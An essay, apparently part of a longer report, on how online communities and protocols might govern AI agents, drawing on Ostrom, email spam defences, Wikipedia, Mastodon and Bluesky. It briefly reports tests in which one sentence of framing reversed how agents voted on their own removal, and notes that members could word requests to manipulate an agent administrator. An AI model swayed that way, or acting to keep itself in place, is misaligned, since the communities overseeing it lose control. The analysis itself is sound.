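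### Whether agents count among those affected

Another of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Her reasons were largely practical. Farmers know their own canal, so they can fit the rules to it, and they are more willing to follow rules they helped write.

A rule against agents affects them, but these reasons apply to them only weakly. An agent may know which instructions confuse other agents, which would help anyone drafting rules. But it usually has no lasting stake in the community, and its opinion may be its operator's, as TomWikiAssist's complaints about Wikipedia may have been. People who think AI systems may have interests of their own could still want agents represented, but they would need to decide whether copies of the same agent have separate interests.

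Operators have a better claim to a vote. The bus enthusiast with fifty agents is a member of her server and should have a vote like any other member. When a company runs agents on a server without belonging to its community, the members would be sensible to ask how a new rule would affect the company, but they need not give it a vote.

Agents also affect the people who deal with them, including some who never chose to. Project Liberty Institute's *AI, Agency, and Protocols* (2026) notes that an agent acting for one person inevitably draws on information about that person's contacts. If a member lets an agent read a private conversation with a friend, the friend has an interest in the rules about agents, even if the friend's account is on another server. Greig reports that the Wikimedia Foundation likewise wants website owners to be able to choose how AI companies' systems interact with their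 services.

Agents and their operators have few institutions to represent them. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the agents and services built around OpenClaw against 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of what a society needs. Ruan found public evidence of at most 19 percent of these functions, or 17 to 30 percent under different assumptions, and no coordination between the institutions that did exist. People who use the same software may not need everything a society needs, so the score itself means little. But the findings suggest that server administrators who wanted to consult "the agents" could contact only individual operators.

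### How email survived spam

Email had to cope with cheap, automated senders decades before AI agents arrived. Its administrators began with blocklists. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie and colleagues started publishing a list of the internet addresses of machines that sent or supported spam. A receiving server could look up the address of any machine trying to deliver a message and refuse the connection if the address was listed. Each administrator chose whether to use a list, and which one. But spammers moved to new machines, including hijacked home computers, and blocking an address could also block innocent customers of the company that owned it.

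The next difficulty was that email's original protocol let any machine put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now deal with this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain publish a list of the machines that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the sending server sign each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain publishes.
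- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do if it doesn't: nothing special, treat the message as suspicious, or reject it.

The third standard is necessary because a scammer can pass SPF with their own domain, which the reader never sees, while the "From" line shows a bank's. But a spammer can also register a new domain and pass all three checks without faking anything, because the checks establish which domain is responsible for a message, not whether anyone wants it.

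In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the rules cover anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. They should keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. Ville de Montréal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* notes that the changes also apply to AOL accounts and that some of them cover small senders.

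For someone who sends 5,000 messages, the two spam limits are 5 and 15 complaints. Recipients do the monitoring by reporting spam as they read their mail, much as Ostrom's farmers watched each other at the irrigation ditch. The penalties are also graduated. A sender whose messages fail authentication may first get a temporary error message describing the fault. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025 with more disruptions, including permanent rejections. A sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3 percent can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

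The threshold counts all messages from the same main domain, so a sender can't avoid it by dividing mail between subdomains. If 27,000 agents shared a supplier's domain and each sent one email a day, with a fifth going to Gmail, those 5,400 messages would make the supplier a bulk sender. But ten domains that each send Gmail 4,000 messages a day can deliver 40,000 without any domain reaching the threshold. Filters may still catch them for other reasons.

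The DMARC rule got senders to do what it required and little more. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin measured the email settings of the web's million most popular domains in July 2026. More than 458,000 had a DMARC record, but only 46.9 percent of those told receivers to quarantine or reject every message that failed the DMARC check. The most common record, which was identical across 58,064 domains, requested no action, and Google's rule accepts such a record.

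### Two companies and a long tail

While email was getting its defences, much of it moved to two companies, Google and Microsoft. By Berezin's count, the share of popular mail-receiving domains that ran their own mail servers fell from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent in July 2026. Google then received mail for 21.8 percent of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8 percent, while the next named provider had 1.9 percent. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) put the two companies' combined share at about 24 percent, using a slightly looser definition.

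These figures probably miss some of the concentration. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, showed that a domain's public mail record can carry the domain's own name even when Google runs the server. They corrected for this with other evidence and found that a handful of companies became more dominant between 2017 and 2021. China and Russia are exceptions, according to a summary of the study from the researchers' university (Patringenaru, 2021).

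Small providers have a larger share when the count isn't limited to popular domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*, which covers 30 million domains, found about three-quarters of email hosting spread among hundreds of regional companies and self-hosted servers. Many of these domains probably belong to small businesses whose web host included email. A domain with two mailboxes counts as much as one with 20,000, so the number of domains is a poor measure of how many people use each provider.

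It is hard to tell how much of the move to Google and Microsoft was due to spam. Companies also wanted shared calendars, less maintenance and better security, and the trend was well under way before 2024. But spam defences did make it harder to run an independent mail server. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs two small mail servers for his family, wrote that Gmail usually marks his messages as spam and that, according to Hotmail, he is on a blocklist. Someone who moves to a large provider no longer has to sort out such problems alone.

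By 2024, two companies could set conditions that a very large share of email senders had to meet. The conditions were mostly reasonable and probably reduced unwanted mail. Email kept some order, but it did not satisfy Ostrom's principle of participation, because the man with the family mail servers had no vote on the conditions.

### Who holds power inside communities

Smaller units don't necessarily share power more widely. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the sociologist Robert Michels' claim that democratic organisations come under the control of a few people as they grow. They found support for the claim in a study of 683 wikis. As wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators more often undid the work of experienced members.

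*Emergence of Integrated Institutions in a Large Population of Self-Governing Communities* (2019), by Seth Frey and Robert Sumner, examines about 5,000 servers for the game Minecraft. Anyone could start a server and players could easily leave, so badly run servers tended to lose their players. Large servers that kept their players had more rules, covering more kinds of problem, and relied more on rules that gave power to administrators. Players may have preferred these rules to chaos, or successful administrators may have had more to protect. The study links the rules to success but doesn't establish whether players would have voted for them.

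In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider uses "implicit feudalism" to describe how online communities, from large platforms to group chats, tolerate highly centralised rule with little accountability. One cause is that running a server takes expertise, so the people who have it can claim power, and they build software with similarly rigid hierarchies. Even on Social.coop, a Mastodon server whose members make decisions together, the technical team sometimes carries out those decisions slowly or not at all.

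A Mastodon member who dislikes an administrator's decision about agents can usually complain or move to another server, but often can't vote. This makes Mastodon's resemblance to Ostrom's irrigation villages less reassuring. The right to leave limits what an administrator can get away with. It also favours members with few friends on their server, because they lose less by moving.

### An agent that carries out a constitution

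Schneider used to think that communities needed predictable software to escape implicit feudalism. He and his collaborators proposed "modular politics", in which a community adds ready-made components to its platform. One component might let members vote on removing an administrator, and the software would carry out the removal automatically if enough of them voted for it. Few communities adopted the idea. People gamed clear rules, and complicated systems gave an advantage to the experts who understood them.

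Schneider now "quite reluctantly" thinks that AI agents may work better. Each community would write a constitution in ordinary language and give it to an agent with an administrator's powers. The constitution could require a vote for some decisions and describe the community's values for cases the rules don't cover. A large enough majority could overrule the agent. Schneider changed his mind because of the long, readable document that Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude and people's experience of letting OpenClaw agents manage their computers.

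This would let people who can't program write enforceable rules, which addresses one cause of implicit feudalism. But whoever pays for the server could still switch off the agent or change its constitution. Members might also learn how to word a request so that the agent grants it. That is a serious weakness in an administrator, because in Rehm's tests a single sentence of framing was enough to reverse how agents voted on their own removal. Schneider himself cites research suggesting that AI in governance mostly replaces managing people with managing bots. His proposal would be much more convincing with evidence from a community that had lived under such an agent for a year.

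### Three ways of deciding about agents

Wikipedia, Mastodon and Bluesky make decisions about AI at three different levels. On March 20, 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. The previous guideline had only banned using the models to create new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing or to help translate an article from a language they know well.

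Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, was worried about agents as well as people, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". But the ban applies to text, whoever submits it, so editors don't have to prove that an account is an agent. They still have to judge how it produced the text, and under the guideline they shouldn't rely on style alone. Since September, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot, but an agent that submits its edits another way won't see the warning.

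A decision by 42 people binds tens of thousands of regular editors, although any of them could have joined the discussion. It covers only the English edition, and other language editions can decide for themselves. It still allows agents to help in other ways. In June, Jimmy Wales suggested that agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

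On Mastodon, each server sets its own rule on AI agents. The server datasci.social bars them, while toot.wales charges them. Administrators can fit the rule to their members and copy what works elsewhere. But suppose 50 of 1,000 servers welcome agents. Each of the other 950 must decide how to handle posts from each of the 50, a total of 47,500 decisions. Blocking all 50 servers would be quick, but it would also cut off their human members.

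Bluesky leaves some moderation decisions to users. Anyone can run a labelling service that tags posts or accounts, for example to mark suspected AI agents. Subscribers choose whether to hide what the service tags, see a warning or ignore the tags. The Bluesky company still removes some accounts and applies its own labels in its app. On Nostr, users depend on their client's filters and the relays they use.

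| Method | Who decides | Whom the decision binds | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for the community (Wikipedia) | Volunteers who join the discussion | Everyone who edits the English edition | Propose a change |
| One rule per server (Mastodon) | Usually the administrator | Accounts on that server | Move to another server |
| A filter for each reader (Bluesky and Nostr) | The reader, within the client's limits | Nobody else | Choose another filter |

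Personal filters respect people's differences best, but they do little to maintain a shared norm. Suppose agents in a discussion ignore a custom of marking film spoilers. A reader who hides the agents sees everyone following the custom, while a newcomer without the filter constantly sees it broken. The two will expect different behavior from others. Filters also save only the reader's attention. The hidden agents can still vote in polls, inflate follower counts and send reports that moderators have to read.

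### A framework for a protocol

Decisions about a protocol affect every server that uses it. In April 2026, the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP), which lets different social apps share users' connections and posts, launched its first community-led governance framework. According to DSNP, more than 100 people contributed, starting in February 2025, at meetings in Taiwan, Geneva, Oslo and the United States. The framework consists of a collaboration agreement, a charter for the protocol and a template for working groups. It builds on a model from the Linux Foundation, and other projects may copy it.

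Anyone interested can join the governance group by registering in a "stakeholder category" and signing the documents. This allows wider participation than email users had in 2024, and an agent's operator could presumably sign up too. But people with time to attend meetings about a protocol are rarely typical of its users. The project was still inviting people to test how participation and representation would work, so it had no record yet of a difficult decision or of a powerful member losing a vote.

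DSNP presents the framework as a response to agents acting without any governance. A protocol's charter can help with part of this, for example by specifying how software should mark an account as an agent's or let its owner withdraw permission. Project Liberty Institute, the protocol's steward, warns that people are building agent protocols and social protocols largely in parallel. If the two groups choose different ways to record who authorised an agent, servers may be unable to use either reliably. Even a good protocol won't settle whether a particular server, such as one for bereaved parents, should admit agents.

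### Free entry, independent servers and stable norms

There is an argument that no arrangement of levels can give an open network everything its members want. It holds that free entry, enforcement by independent servers and stable norms across the network can't all last together:

1. Anyone can add accounts or servers for almost nothing.
2. Each server decides for itself whom to exclude, and its decisions don't bind the others.
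3. An offender whom one server excludes can therefore continue elsewhere or return from a new server.
4. Every server has to deal with every new offender separately, which takes more work in total than creating one.
5. Moderators have limited time, so if offenders arrive fast enough, many breaches go unanswered.
6. People who keep seeing unanswered breaches stop expecting others to follow the norm, and it erodes.

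Suppose an operator spends $30 a day on three new domains and sets up a server full of agents on each. If 1,000 administrators each take two minutes to block each server, they work a combined 100 hours a day on blocking.

If the argument is right, a network can keep only two of three things: free entry, independent servers and stable norms. Reddit has free sign-up and many stable norms, but one company can ban an account from every community on the site. A private group of servers can keep its norms and its independence by refusing newcomers. Nostr keeps free entry and independent relays, but its users have to accept that strangers may not follow any norms.

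Steps 4 to 6 depend on how much work things take and on what people see, so the argument isn't a proof. Denylists already weaken step 4, since one investigation of the three new servers can serve all 1,000 administrators. But administrators who rely on a denylist hand part of their judgment to whoever keeps it.

Email is a weaker counterexample than it first seems, because it has formally kept free entry and independence but lost some of both in practice. Anyone can still set up a mail server, no authority can force others to accept its messages, and most people's inboxes remain usable. But new servers struggle to get their mail accepted, and Google and Microsoft now do much of the enforcement. The norm that survived is also narrow, covering only unwanted bulk mail. Older etiquette, such as replying below the quoted text, had no comparable enforcement and largely disappeared. Step 6 is also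 weaker for email, because most messages are private and only the recipients can see a breach.

Clusters of approved servers give up free entry more openly. Mastodon has a setting that limits a server to exchanging posts with servers its administrator has approved, so an operator who buys a thousand domains still can't reach anyone in the cluster without approval. Such clusters are hard to expand because, if every pair of servers has to agree to connect, n servers need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, which is 435 for 30 servers and 499,500 for 1,000. A larger cluster needs a common procedure for admitting servers, and probably common sign-up standards too, since one careless member could let in thousands of agents. These shared rules take away some of each server's independence. The arrangement is much like the nested governance Ostrom described. It seems workable for a few dozen servers whose administrators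 know each other, but it offers little to a newcomer who wants to reach the whole network.

Cheap automated moderation is the most serious challenge to the argument because it casts doubt on step 5. Suppose a language model can check a post for a hundredth of a cent. A server that receives 10,000 posts a day could check them all for $1, however few volunteers it had. Every server that receives a post has to check it again, so checking a post that reaches 300 servers costs the network 3 cents, perhaps far more than the post cost to write. But no administrator pays more than about a dollar a day or has to rely on another's decisions.

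Automated moderation could let independent servers enforce written rules without closing sign-up, as long as they can also handle appeals. It would do less for unwritten customs, and an agent that obeys only because software deletes its posts isn't following a norm. The servers might also be less independent than they seem. If most administrators used a model from the same supplier, an update could change what counts as an insult on thousands of servers overnight, without a vote by members or administrators.
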